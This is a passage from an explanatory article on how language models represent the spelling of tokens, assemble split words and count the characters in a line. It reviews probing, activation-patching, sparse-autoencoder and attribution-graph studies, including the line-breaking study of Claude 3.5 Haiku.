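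Hiraoka and Inui then looked for the letters in the embeddings by training one probe for each of a token's first five letters. Each probe took the token's embedding and predicted which of the 26 letters of the alphabet was in that position. For the three models with large vocabularies, the probe identified the first letter of unfamiliar tokens more than 80% of the time. Accuracy fell with each later letter, faster than the accuracy of the model's own spelling. Amber's embeddings gave poor results even for the first letter.

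A model can spell better than such a probe because the probe has to spell tokens that were not in its training data, so it can use only patterns that many tokens share. The model received all of its tokens in training, and because each has its own embedding, the later layers can learn each token's spelling separately. A probe's failure on new tokens therefore doesn't show that the model lacks their spelling.

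To find out where the later letters come from, Hiraoka and Inui probed every layer while the model was spelling. For the k in "token", for example, the probe received the vector at the final o of "token : t o". In three of the models, accuracy was fairly high in the early layers, fell in the middle and then rose sharply until it was almost perfect. In Amber, the late rise was smaller. In Llama 3 8B, the sharp rise came a little before the middle of the network.

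High accuracy near the output is expected because the last vector determines the next token, which is the letter. The layer where accuracy starts to rise is more informative. In three of the four models, attention to the token being spelled was also highest in that layer. Heads there may well retrieve information about the next letter from that token, though attention weights alone aren't enough to show this.

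### How much spelling the embeddings contain

Earlier studies seem to contradict Hiraoka and Inui's conclusion that embeddings don't fully encode a token's letters. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) found that a probe could often tell from an embedding whether a token contained a given letter. Itzhak and Levy (2022) reported that the embeddings of GPT-2 and of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, were enough to spell up to a third of the vocabulary.

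The findings are easier to reconcile than the conclusions, because the studies measured different things. Kaushal and Mahowald tested whether a token contains a given letter, for which guessing scores 50%, while Hiraoka and Inui tested which of 26 letters is in a given position. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) repeated the yes-or-no test and noted that the highest accuracies in the 2022 paper were for the letter z alone. Over all letters, the probe scored 88.0% on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Part of this accuracy came from token length, because a long token is more likely to contain any given letter. When Sato and Sasano matched the lengths of tokens with and without the letter, the score fell to 84.0%.

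Even 84% accuracy is far from knowing how a token is spelled. If a probe answered each of the 26 questions with that accuracy and its errors were independent, it would get all 26 right for only about 1% of tokens. Similarly, the embeddings are enough to spell only a third of the vocabulary.

The kind of probe also matters. Hiraoka and Inui used a probe with three layers because a linear one couldn't extract the letters. Yet Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, found letters with linear probes in all 16 open models they tested (0.6 to 14 billion parameters). Their task was easier in some respects, since they asked for such things as the first or last letter of a common word, and a word could consist of several tokens. If the training and test sets both include words that end in the token "ing", a probe can learn that this token means a final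 g without learning anything general about spelling. They acknowledge this limitation.

Their experiment also separated the letters a network represents whenever it receives a word from those it represents only when a question requires them. One prompt was *The word "cat" appears in this sentence.* The mask prevents the vectors for "cat" from depending on anything after the word. For the other prompt, *The last letter of the word "cat" is*, the probe read the final position, where the model has to produce the answer.

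Acharya and colleagues compared each probe with a floor, the best score a predictor could reach from simple facts such as the word's length or its letters without their order. In the sentence without a question, a probe on the word's last token predicted the last letter better than the floor by 31 percentage points on average. The embedding alone accounted for 73% of this advantage.

When the prompt included the question, a second signal appeared in the later half of the network, and it was stronger in larger models. In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the probe beat the floor by 25.7 points at the answer position and 30.7 at the word. In Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, the probe beat the floor by 43.4 points at the answer position and 34.4 at the word. About 70% of the question's effect depended on asking for the last letter specifically, while asking something else about the word's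 letters contributed only 8%.

The embeddings thus contain part of the spelling, and the later layers make more of it readable when the task requires it. Acharya and colleagues can't tell whether those layers compute something new, combine information from several tokens or only convert existing information into a linear form. The contrast is clearest for word length. A linear probe could hardly read it from the word's own vectors, but scored 38 points above the floor at the answer position when the prompt asked for the length and gave three examples.

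### How a network learns letters that no token displays

Sato and Sasano studied how spelling gets into the embeddings. They trained small GPT-2-type models on English web text and on altered versions of it. For each text, they trained one model with byte-pair encoding and another with every word as a single token. They then used the yes-or-no probe to test whether the embeddings revealed a token's letters. The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent; guessing would score about 50.

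| Training text | Byte-pair encoding | Whole words as tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 66.7 | 61.2 |
| Each vocabulary item replaced by its own fixed random string | 53.8 | 50.0 |
| Each letter replaced at random every time | 58.2 | 50.0 |

The strangest result is in the bottom row, where byte-pair encoding scored 58.2% on gibberish without any regular spelling. The information must have come from the tokeniser. In the toy vocabulary of the earlier section, the first merge joins e and s wherever they meet, so the token s never follows the token e or the token ne. A network can learn from this gap that e and ne have something in common, which is their last letter. A real tokeniser has tens of thousands of merges, which leave many such gaps.

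To confirm this explanation, Sato and Sasano built a tokeniser with fixed merge rules and a vocabulary of all strings of one to three letters. On random text, the probe scored 62.4%. When they replaced the tokens with random ones of the same length, which removed the traces of the merges, the score fell to 50.1%.

English spelling is a second source of evidence, because some letters rarely follow others. To isolate it, Sato and Sasano removed the influence of merges by cutting every word into groups of three letters, so that "enterprise" became ent-erp-ris-e. The probe scored 80.3% on tokens inside a word but only 50.1%, no better than guessing, on tokens at the start of one. A token inside a word follows another piece of the same word, which limits the letters that can come next.

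Neither source is available when every word is a single token, but the probe still scored 61.2% on ordinary English. Meaning provides some of the remaining evidence. *Slip*, *slide* and *slope* begin with the same letters and have related meanings, so their embeddings may be similar. Grammar contributes too, since adverbs often end in *-ly* and past tenses in *-ed*. When Sato and Sasano stripped the endings from all words before training, the score fell to 57.3%.

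These models were small, and a large model may rely on other evidence, since its training text probably contains many passages in which someone spells out a word. Sato and Sasano could not rule out that the small models' training text also contained direct information about spelling, such as word lists or spelling rules.

The indirect route also leaves models slightly less accurate at predicting ordinary text. Prediction improved when Rabe and colleagues trained models with spelling added to the embeddings, and they estimate that reaching the same accuracy without the added spelling would take about 8% more computation. The gain came from the letters themselves, because adding one shared vector to all tokens brought no improvement. Knowing which letters a token contains mattered more than knowing their order. In the largest models, the prediction error fell from 2.912 to 2.897 with the full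 spelling and to 2.899 with the letters but not their order. For a smaller model, the benefit didn't shrink when they trained it on ten times as much text.

### Letter tasks in current models

Models spell words much better than they edit them. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the strongest of the main token models spelled 81.8% of words correctly, but inserted a letter correctly in only 31.5% of cases and deleted one correctly in 41.1%. The same model spelled 99.8% of random strings correctly, evidently because tokenisers have few long tokens for such strings and split them into small pieces.

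*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer open models with between 2 and 32 billion parameters. With four examples in the prompt, most of the larger ones scored at least 90% at saying whether a string contained a given letter, whether it was a palindrome and how many characters it had. Larger models did better. On string length, for example, the Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters scored 69.8%, 88.0% and 95.8%.

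Tokens still affected these scores. Without examples or written reasoning, the models gave the correct length for 97.7% of single-token English words, but only 46.2% of words with six or more tokens. Words with many tokens are also long, which could explain part of the drop. However, Larni and colleagues also tested random strings of the same lengths as the English words. Random strings have about 1.9 characters per token, against 3.2 for English, so their letters are easier to recover. Across all tasks, random strings were easier than English in 23 of the 25 comparisons that showed a clear difference.

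Written reasoning can help because a model that first spells out a word gives each letter its own token. Accuracy for the words with the most tokens was 75% with reasoning and 46.2% without it. But reasoning doesn't always help, and Qwen3.6-27B was worse at recognising palindromes with it (88.6%) than without it (95.2%).

Two harder tasks show that these models don't have a general ability to work with characters. One was to count the single-letter changes that turn one string into another. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 89.0% on it, and no other model scored above 43%. The other was to extract the text between two numbered character positions in a document of several hundred words, and the best score was 6.75%. All these models are open and fairly small, so the largest commercial models may do better.

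Counting a particular letter is especially difficult when the model has to answer immediately. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was one, two or three equally often, and the models had to give it as their next token. They scored close to the 33% that guessing would give. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly gave the same answer, usually "1", whatever the word.

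Datta and colleagues argue that the models often compute the right count but then fail to output it. Using probes, they found information about counts in the early and middle layers. Their patching experiments suggest that a few components near the end of the network, mainly the last two MLPs, lower the score of the correct answer.

The probe evidence is weaker than it looks, because a word in which a letter occurs three times is usually long, and a probe can use length to guess the count. Acharya and colleagues had this problem in their own counting task. A predictor given only the word's length reached 43.9%, compared with 31.1% for always giving the most common answer, and the probes beat the floor in only 2 of the 16 models. After Acharya and colleagues redesigned the task to remove this and similar shortcuts, the probes beat the floor in 14 models. The vectors therefore seem to contain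 some information about counts, but a probe that can use length will overstate how much. Datta and colleagues did not control for such shortcuts.

### From fragments to words

A network also has to join tokens into words, which researchers call detokenisation. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, first showed that Llama 2 7B distinguishes words from meaningless combinations of tokens. They made these combinations by shuffling the tokens of real words, keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier that compared the vector at the last token with its nearest neighbours could hardly separate the two groups in the first layers, but by layer 13 it was right 89% of the time. With the vector at the second-to-last token, where the word was still incomplete, it reached only 61%.

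Next, they split words that are normally single tokens, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked which entry in the embedding table was most similar to the vector at the last piece. In the middle layers, the closest entry was the original word more than 80% of the time. When they introduced a typo instead, the closest entry was the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time.

Words that are always split into several tokens have no entry of their own in the embedding table, so they need a different test. Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at the last token of such a word and inserted that single vector in place of the word's tokens in a new prompt, with an instruction to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the complete word in up to 64% of cases. It failed to repeat 22.6% of the words with a vector from any layer.

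### Where the fragments meet

Busigin and Pinter used activation patching to find the components of Llama 2 7B that do this work. To compare the vectors of whole and split words, as described earlier, they used cosine similarity:

c = (h_split · h_whole) / (‖h_split‖ ‖h_whole‖)

Here h_split is the vector at the last piece and h_whole is the vector for the intact word, both taken from the second-to-last layer. A value near 1 means the network produces almost the same vector for both versions.

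They then built pairs of split words that share one piece. In some pairs, the second piece is the same. The split po-or gives a vector close to that of "poor" (c = 0.91), while err-or gives one much less like that of "error" (c = 0.48). The input at the second piece is "or" both times, so the difference must come from the first piece through attention. In other pairs, the first piece is the same, as in fo-lder (0.94) and fo-od (0.51).

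For pairs like po-or and err-or, Busigin and Pinter took the output of the attention heads in layer 1 at "or" from the successful run and put it into the failed one. They count layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second of 32. They then measured how similar the final vector had become to that of "poor". In a check of this result, the average similarity to the successful word was 0.44 without the patch, 0.69 with it, and 0.91 in the successful run itself, so the patch closed

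(0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44) = 0.53

or 53% of the gap. No other single component had such a large effect. Patching in the attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8%, which shows that the disturbance alone doesn't explain the result. The patch also changed the model's predictions. Its most likely next token matched the one for the intact word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%.

The result was very different for pairs like fo-lder and fo-od, which start with the same piece. The attention heads bring almost the same information to the second position in both words, so patching their output closed only 1% of the gap. Patching the output of the MLP in layer 1 closed 53%.

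| Pair | Piece that differs | Gap closed by layer 1 attention | Gap closed by layer 1 MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| po-or, err-or | First | 53% | Less than 53% |
| fo-lder, fo-od | Second | 1% | 53% |

Busigin and Pinter conclude that detokenisation has two stages. Attention first copies information about the earlier piece to the position of the last one, and the MLP then combines that information with the last piece. Three attention heads in layer 1 account for most of the first stage, since patching all three at once closed 39% of the gap.

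Early attention also carries information between separate words, so the effect might not have come from joining fragments. To test this, Busigin and Pinter applied the same patch to pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that suits both cases, the patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for these pairs.

The model needs more layers to assemble words with more pieces. By layer 2, the vector at the last position of a two-piece word contains most of what the model needs. For a six-piece word, this takes until layer 6. The middle positions help pass information along. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the vectors at all middle positions with vectors from failed runs, the final similarity fell by up to 9% for three-piece words and up to 21% for five-piece words.

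### Position encoding and the speed of assembly

Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. The number of layers the process took varied between models, and the way a model encodes position predicted it best. For seven of the twelve, the table lists the first layer at which a patch at the last piece closes at least 80% of the gap.

| Model | Position encoding | Number of layers | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
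|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned vectors | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned vectors | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned vectors | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Like rotary encoding, ALiBi uses the distance between two tokens, lowering their matching score in proportion to it. The models at the bottom of the table instead add a learned vector for each position to the embedding, so a token and the one before it have a different pair of position vectors at every point in the text. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head in a rotary model can therefore pick out the previous token immediately, while the older design needs several layers to identify it.

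They haven't tested this explanation, and the twelve models differ in other ways too. However, GPT-J and OPT 6.7B have the same tokeniser, the same vector size and a similar number of parameters, and GPT-J reaches the threshold at layer 1 while OPT reaches it at layer 10. Training two models that differ only in their position encodings would show whether the encoding causes the difference.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied the attention stage in GPT-2 without running the model at all. If e is a token's embedding and p its position vector, the main part of a first-layer head's matching score for the token at position i and an earlier one at position j is

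(eᵢ + pᵢ) W (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ = eᵢWeⱼᵀ + pᵢWpⱼᵀ + eᵢWpⱼᵀ + pᵢWeⱼᵀ

where W combines the head's query and key matrices. This leaves out a rescaling and two terms that depend only on the earlier token.

The first term on the right depends only on which two tokens are involved, so Kamoda and colleagues could calculate it for any pair in the vocabulary. For the piece "iens", one head gives the highest score to "sap", as in "sapiens", and the next highest to "Al", as in "Aliens". For "Jackson", the same head gives high scores to Peter, Jesse and Michael. The second term depends only on the tokens' positions and is larger when they are close together. Together, the two terms direct attention to nearby tokens that often belong with the current one, as the first stage of detokenisation requires.

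GPT-2 therefore has heads in its first layer that link fragments. The larger versions that Busigin and Pinter tested still need at least seven layers to assemble a word, so assembling it evidently takes more than finding the right fragment.

### Is there a stored lexicon?

Kaplan and colleagues describe the second stage as retrieval. In their account, the network has an inner lexicon, a store of words in its MLPs that is larger than the tokeniser's vocabulary. Once attention has collected the pieces, the MLPs find the matching word and add its representation to the stream. Earlier work on MLPs makes this idea plausible. In its simplest form, an MLP computes

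m = f(k₁ · h) v₁ + f(k₂ · h) v₂ + … + f(kₙ · h) vₙ

where h is the incoming vector and f is a function that is close to zero for most negative inputs. Each k works like a search key, and the matching v is what the MLP adds when the key fits h. A dictionary would have one key for "po followed by or" and a value that stands for "poor".

The best evidence for retrieval comes from removing MLP outputs. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and looked for layers where the MLP's output resembled the embedding of the whole word. Only about 5% of layers met this condition. When they removed the MLP output in those layers, the share of words that could be read from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of MLP outputs at random had little effect.

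The removal also made the model worse at recalling facts about a word. When Kaplan and colleagues split country names and asked for the capitals, the model was right 88% of the time. Removing outputs at random lowered this to 74%, and removing the outputs that resembled the country's name lowered it to 41%.

Busigin and Pinter reject the idea that the model looks words up in a dictionary. They multiplied the output of the layer 1 MLP by factors between 0 and 4. The similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 as the factor rose from 0 to 1, and declined beyond 1. They argue that a lookup would have produced a sudden jump when the right entry was found, and that the smooth curve therefore rules out discrete retrieval.

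This argument has a weakness, because multiplying the output changes how much of it reaches the later layers but not how the MLP computed it. If the MLP had looked up a finished vector for "poor", that vector at half its size would still point in the right direction, and the similarity could rise just as smoothly. A better test would vary the signal that the MLP receives from the attention heads and check whether its output changes gradually or suddenly.

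Other results by Busigin and Pinter are stronger evidence against a simple dictionary. The similarity was still 0.78 without the layer 1 MLP, but if one MLP retrieved the finished word, removing its output should leave little of the word behind. In pairs that differ in their first piece, the MLPs' contribution was spread over several layers, peaking at 28% in layer 2.

The two accounts are also closer than the word "lexicon" suggests. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft", meaning that the network combines several vectors to represent a word and may store the same word in more than one layer. The new evidence contradicts a lexicon with one separate entry per word, but is compatible with a soft one. In any case, the weights must contain some knowledge of individual words, because the pieces "po" and "or" don't indicate that "poor" means having little money.

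The studies also give different timings, but for different events. Busigin and Pinter found that the information needed to form the word is mostly in place by layer 2. Kaplan and colleagues found that the vector starts to resemble the word's embedding only several layers later. Both findings can be true if the early layers combine the pieces and the following layers make the result more like the word's embedding.

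Feucht and colleagues (2024) found another sign that the network treats a group of tokens as a unit. In the early layers, the vector at the last token of a word loses information about the word's earlier tokens. This happens less when the preceding token is a separate word. The loss may make the word's letters harder to recover from that vector, although later layers can still attend to the earlier tokens directly.

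All the pairs in Busigin and Pinter's experiments are English words that the tokeniser normally keeps whole, because their measure needs the intact word for comparison. Rare words, technical terms and most unusual names, which a model regularly receives in pieces, have no intact version. Kaplan and colleagues did test such words, but their method shows only that the complete word can be recovered from one vector, not which components put it together.

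Detokenisation can fail even for common words. Busigin and Pinter found that a single direction in the vectors at layer 2 of Llama 2 7B predicts whether detokenisation will succeed, with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in ordinary sentences. A developer could use this direction as a probe to detect a failure before the model starts its reply.

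## How a model senses the length of a line

Language models that struggle to count the letters in a word can still count the characters in a line fairly accurately. The count helps them predict line breaks in source code, email archives and court rulings, which often break every line at or before a fixed width. The tokens a model receives don't include their lengths in characters, so it has to learn the lengths and add them up. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, does this.

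They began with probes and patching and made little progress. What got them further was a sparse dictionary and an attribution graph.

### Features without labels

A probe can only find a property that someone has thought to label. A sparse dictionary needs no labels. It is a small network, usually a sparse autoencoder, that rewrites each of the model's vectors x as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Leaving out constant offsets, it computes

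fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, eᵢ is the vector that detects it, and fᵢ is its activation, or how strongly it is present. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activations, which keeps most of them at zero. Every direction has length one, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller, without setting more activations to zero.

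Suppose x is (2, 2) and the list contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The first two directions together reproduce x with activations of 2 each, and the third reproduces it alone with an activation of 2.83. The penalty is 4λ for the pair and 2.83λ for the single direction, so training favours the single direction. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for from the texts that activate it most.

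An ordinary dictionary covers one layer. Much of what is in the residual stream at one layer is still there at the next, so separate dictionaries would list the same feature many times. A crosscoder trains one dictionary on several layers at once. Each feature has a single activation but a separate direction dᵢ(ℓ) for each layer ℓ that it helps to reconstruct, and the loss adds up the errors of all the layers:

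Σ_ℓ ‖x(ℓ) − Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ(ℓ)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σ_ℓ ‖dᵢ(ℓ)‖

Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder with 10 million features.

An attribution graph links the features that are active on one particular prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features at each position and the likely next tokens, and each link has a number for how much one node contributed to another. If feature s has activation f_s and direction d_s, and e_t is the vector that detects feature t, the direct contribution of s to t is

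f_s (d_s · e_t)

With an activation of 2 and a dot product of 0.6, s contributes 1.2. When the route passes through an attention head, the program also multiplies by the head's matrices and by the attention weight, fixed at its value in that run. The basic graph therefore shows what a head copied but not why it attended where it did. A further calculation explains the attention by splitting the head's matching score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two positions.

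### What critics object to

The reconstruction is never exact, and the explanation leaves out whatever the features miss. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, an Anthropic paper from 2025, reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts tried. Dictionaries also miss more in some models than in others. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), which repeats part of the line-breaking study on open models, compared the average vector for each character count with the part of it that selected dictionary features could express. The two nearly matched in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B but differed visibly in GPT-2.

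A dictionary can also split one property into several features. Gurnee and colleagues found three that respond to counts of roughly 20 to 45 characters. One is active whatever the line width, one is more active in documents with long lines, and one is more active near the end of a line. Dictionaries of three sizes produced features with very similar ranges, so the bigger dictionaries didn't just cut the continuous range of counts into finer slices.

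Results on practical tasks have been weak, including in the evaluation of probing tasks mentioned earlier. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes did better than probes on dictionary features at detecting harmful requests of unfamiliar kinds, and it cut back its research on dictionary features. T-Tech also found that machine-written descriptions of position features often sounded plausible but missed what the features track.

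For line breaking, the most important objection is to the method's assumption that each concept has its own independent direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many concepts instead lie along curves or surfaces, which they call manifolds. A dictionary can capture a curve with a compact group of features whose combinations contain the whole curve, or with many features that each cover one stretch of it. In the second case, someone who inspects a single feature sees only one stretch and can't tell from it that the curve continues.

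### Forty-two characters and a word that needs ten

In the main example of Gurnee and colleagues, a text about an engineering project has lines of at most 50 characters. The unfinished last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs 10 characters with the space before it and the full stop after it. Only 8 remain, so a line break should come next. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which fits.

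A model has to infer the line width from the line breaks, each of which gives a lower and an upper bound. If the Gettysburg Address is wrapped at 40 characters, the first line, "Four score and seven years ago our", has 34 characters. The next word, "fathers", would have brought it to 42, so the width is between 34 and 41. The second line has exactly 40 characters, and the next word, "a", would have brought it to 42, so the width must be 40 or 41. Claude 3.5 Haiku adapted to every width that Gurnee and colleagues tried, from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line it usually predicted the breaks in the right places.

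To do this, the model needs four quantities.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Where the model represents it |
|---|---|---|
| Characters in the line so far | 42 | At each token, from the first layers |
| Line width | About 50 | At the newline tokens |
| Characters remaining | 8 | At the current token, about a third of the way through the network |
| Length of the next word | 10 | At the current token, near the end of the network |

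### Adding up the token lengths

The embeddings contain information about each token's length, and attention heads can add these lengths up. In the simplest design, which Gurnee and colleagues describe as a toy model, one head would be enough. It might give 5% of its attention to each token since the last newline and the rest to the newline itself. Each token contributes a fixed direction multiplied by the token's length in characters, and the newline contributes nothing. If the last line of the example has eight tokens of 7, 5, 7, 7, 3, 1, 5 and 7 characters, the output is 0.05 × 42 = 2.1 times that direction. The design fails after 20 tokens, because they take up all of the head's attention.

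Claude 3.5 Haiku uses several heads in its first two layers, which Gurnee and colleagues number 0 and 1, to count the characters in a line. For about the first four tokens of a line, one head in layer 0 attends only to the last newline, and its output favours counts between 5 and 20. It then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. Once it no longer attends to the newline at all, the line must be about eight tokens long, and at roughly five characters per token the output favours a default count of 40. The output then shifts towards lower counts if the tokens the head attends to are short, and towards higher counts if they are long. For the eight tokens above, the default is already close to the true count of 42.

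Other heads make the same kind of estimate but switch away from the newline at different distances, so together they cover the whole line. The five main heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, meaning that their prediction accounts for 93% of the variation in the true count. Eleven heads from layers 0 and 1 reach 0.97, because the layer 1 heads also refine the layer 0 estimate. The MLPs have about a quarter of the attention heads' effect on the count.

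### Ten features along one curve

The first sign of the count was in the attribution graph, where two features active on the word "called" seemed to respond to particular stretches of a line, roughly characters 35–55 and 45–65. Gurnee and colleagues then averaged each feature's activation at each character count and found a family of ten such features. Each is active over its own range, neighbouring ranges overlap, and the ranges get wider at higher counts. Neurons called place cells respond in a similar way to an animal's location.

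For most counts, two of the ten features are active, one fading as the other grows, which suggested a path running from one feature's direction to the next. To look for it, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variation among the 150 averages. The averages form a twisting curve like a helix in the first three directions and a more complicated twist in the other three. Rebuilding the vectors from the ten features alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

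A linear probe doesn't reveal any of this. A probe trained on the vectors after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but that score doesn't prove that the model stores the count along a straight line. A curve shaped like a spiral staircase would give the same result, because height alone predicts the number of steps almost perfectly.

The score also makes the estimates look more precise than they are. If counts were evenly spread from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 would leave a typical error of about 5 characters. A separate probe that chose among all 150 counts also had a typical error of 5. That is accurate enough to tell the start of a line from the end, but an error of that size can easily put a short word on the wrong side of the line break.

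### Why a straight line would do worse

The model could represent 150 counts with 150 directions, but that would use a large part of the residual stream. A single direction would use little of it but would have two drawbacks.

The first is crowding. Noise sets a minimum distance between neighbouring counts, so on a straight line the vector for 150 would have to be about 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers handle such differences badly because they rescale vectors before most computations, which removes most of the information in a vector's length and leaves its direction. On a curve that bends back and forth through several dimensions, the counts can all have similar lengths and still be far apart.

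The second drawback of representing counts along a straight line is that it makes two counts hard to compare. The dot product of an attention head's query and key simply multiplies the two numbers. A count of 42 and a line width of 50 give 2,100, while the same count and a width of 100 give 4,200, even though that line is less than half full. The product grows with both numbers and has no peak where they match.

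On a circle, it does, for the same reason as in rotary position encoding. If a count i and a width k are points on one circle, and T is the number of characters in a full turn, their dot product is

cos(2π(i − k)/T)

which is largest when i equals k. If the head's matrices first rotate the count by the angle for 8 characters, the largest value comes when i is 8 less than k.

One circle gives a very broad peak, though. With T at 150, two counts 8 characters apart still have a similarity of 0.94. The peak narrows if we add a second circle that turns twice as fast and a third that turns three times as fast, for six dimensions in all, as this invented example shows.

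| Difference in characters | Similarity on one circle | Average over three circles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| 50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| 75 | −1.00 | −0.33 |

The last column falls, rises and falls again. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in the model and call it ringing. Vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, those further apart point in partly opposite directions, and those further still are somewhat similar again. The researchers show mathematically that ringing results from fitting a long row of points, each meant to resemble only its neighbours, into a few dimensions as well as possible. In a simulation, they put 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, made near neighbours attract each other and all other pairs repel, and got the same pattern.

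The model's curve is only approximately a set of circles, because the ranges widen towards the end of the line and the curve doesn't close. Still, a description using circles accounts for at most 10% less of the variation than the best possible description with the same number of dimensions.

### Comparing the count with the width

The model represents the width at the newline tokens, where other features respond to the number of characters since the previous newline. A partly different set of heads does this counting. Gurnee and colleagues did not find out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width. It might use the longest line or give more weight to recent ones.

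Attention heads called boundary heads make the comparison. The query comes from the current word and contains the count, while the key comes from an earlier newline and contains the width. In the example, the pair of features that contributed most to one head's matching score represented a count of 35–50 characters so far and a previous line of 40–60 characters.

To see how the head does this for all counts, Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes for the count and 150 for the width and compared their directions. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the two sets is at most about 0.25. After the head's query and key matrices transform them, the similarity reaches almost 1, and each count's direction aligns with that of a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full, whatever the width. A random head from the same layer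 showed almost no such structure.

Later layers could not distinguish 5 characters left from 17 using the first boundary head alone, because its output is about the same in both cases. Two more heads in the same layer use different offsets, and their outputs change most where the first head's output changes least. The sum of the three outputs traces a curve in two dimensions, with the possible numbers of characters left evenly spaced along it. Similar groups of about three heads occur in other layers.

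### Comparing the remainder with the next word

A line with 8 characters left still has room for "tin", so the model has to combine the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to produce. It does this late in the network. The strongest feature in the attribution graph is active when the next word would not fit. It raises the probability of a line break and lowers that of "aluminum". Its two largest inputs are a feature that promotes "aluminum" and one that responds to the approaching end of the line. Other features suppress the line break when the next word just fits.

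This comparison is easy because, at about 90% of the network's depth, the remainder and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. If we plot the remainder r on the horizontal axis and the word length j on the vertical axis, the line r = j separates the words that fit from those that don't. A single linear step is enough to determine which side a point lies on. On real text, a boundary of this kind predicted whether a line break should come next with an AUROC of 0.91.

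This covers only the most likely next word. A more thorough method would take the probability of every word that is too long and move it to the line break. Gurnee and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing the model's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without line breaks. The two sets of predictions were quite different, so the model doesn't seem to work that way. How it handles words of several tokens is still an open question.

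### Changing the count inside the model

The evidence so far shows that the model represents these quantities in a form that would suit the task. To test whether the model uses them, Gurnee and colleagues removed the count from an early layer by zeroing the vectors' components along the count's main directions. Predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. As a control, they also removed the same number of random directions.

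They also replaced one count with another. If μ(c) is the average vector at count c, the edited vector is

h′ = h − μ(42) + μ(c)

They made this change in three neighbouring early layers, at the last two words of the example, and adjusted the earlier word to match. The line should appear to have plenty of room when c is low and none when c is high. The model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly, even when only the six dimensions of the curve were edited. The same method worked on the two dimensions that hold the number of characters remaining. These tests use average vectors and leave the rest of the vector unchanged, so they disturb the model less than swapping in the whole vector from another text.

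### Strings that disturb the count

If the heads count from the last newline, drawing their attention elsewhere should disrupt the count. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of these heads also attend to the string @@. In files that record changes to code, this string marks the end of a header, so it makes sense to start counting after it.

They inserted @@ into the aluminum example, where it has no such function, without changing the line's length. The heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one now attended to @@ as well, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly.

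Any odd insertion might have had this effect, so they tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break somewhat from its original 0.79, but a line break remained the most likely next token. A few lowered it a lot, and most of those were also code symbols or separators, such as >> and }}. Pairs that drew more attention away from the newline generally lowered the probability more. This is a correlation, but the experimenters had predicted the effect from the mechanism before they tested it, which makes it stronger evidence than an explanation found afterwards.

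The effect also appears when the model is asked directly which of two pieces of text is shorter. It can choose wrongly if one of them contains @@, whichever order the options are in.

### Why probes and patching had not been enough

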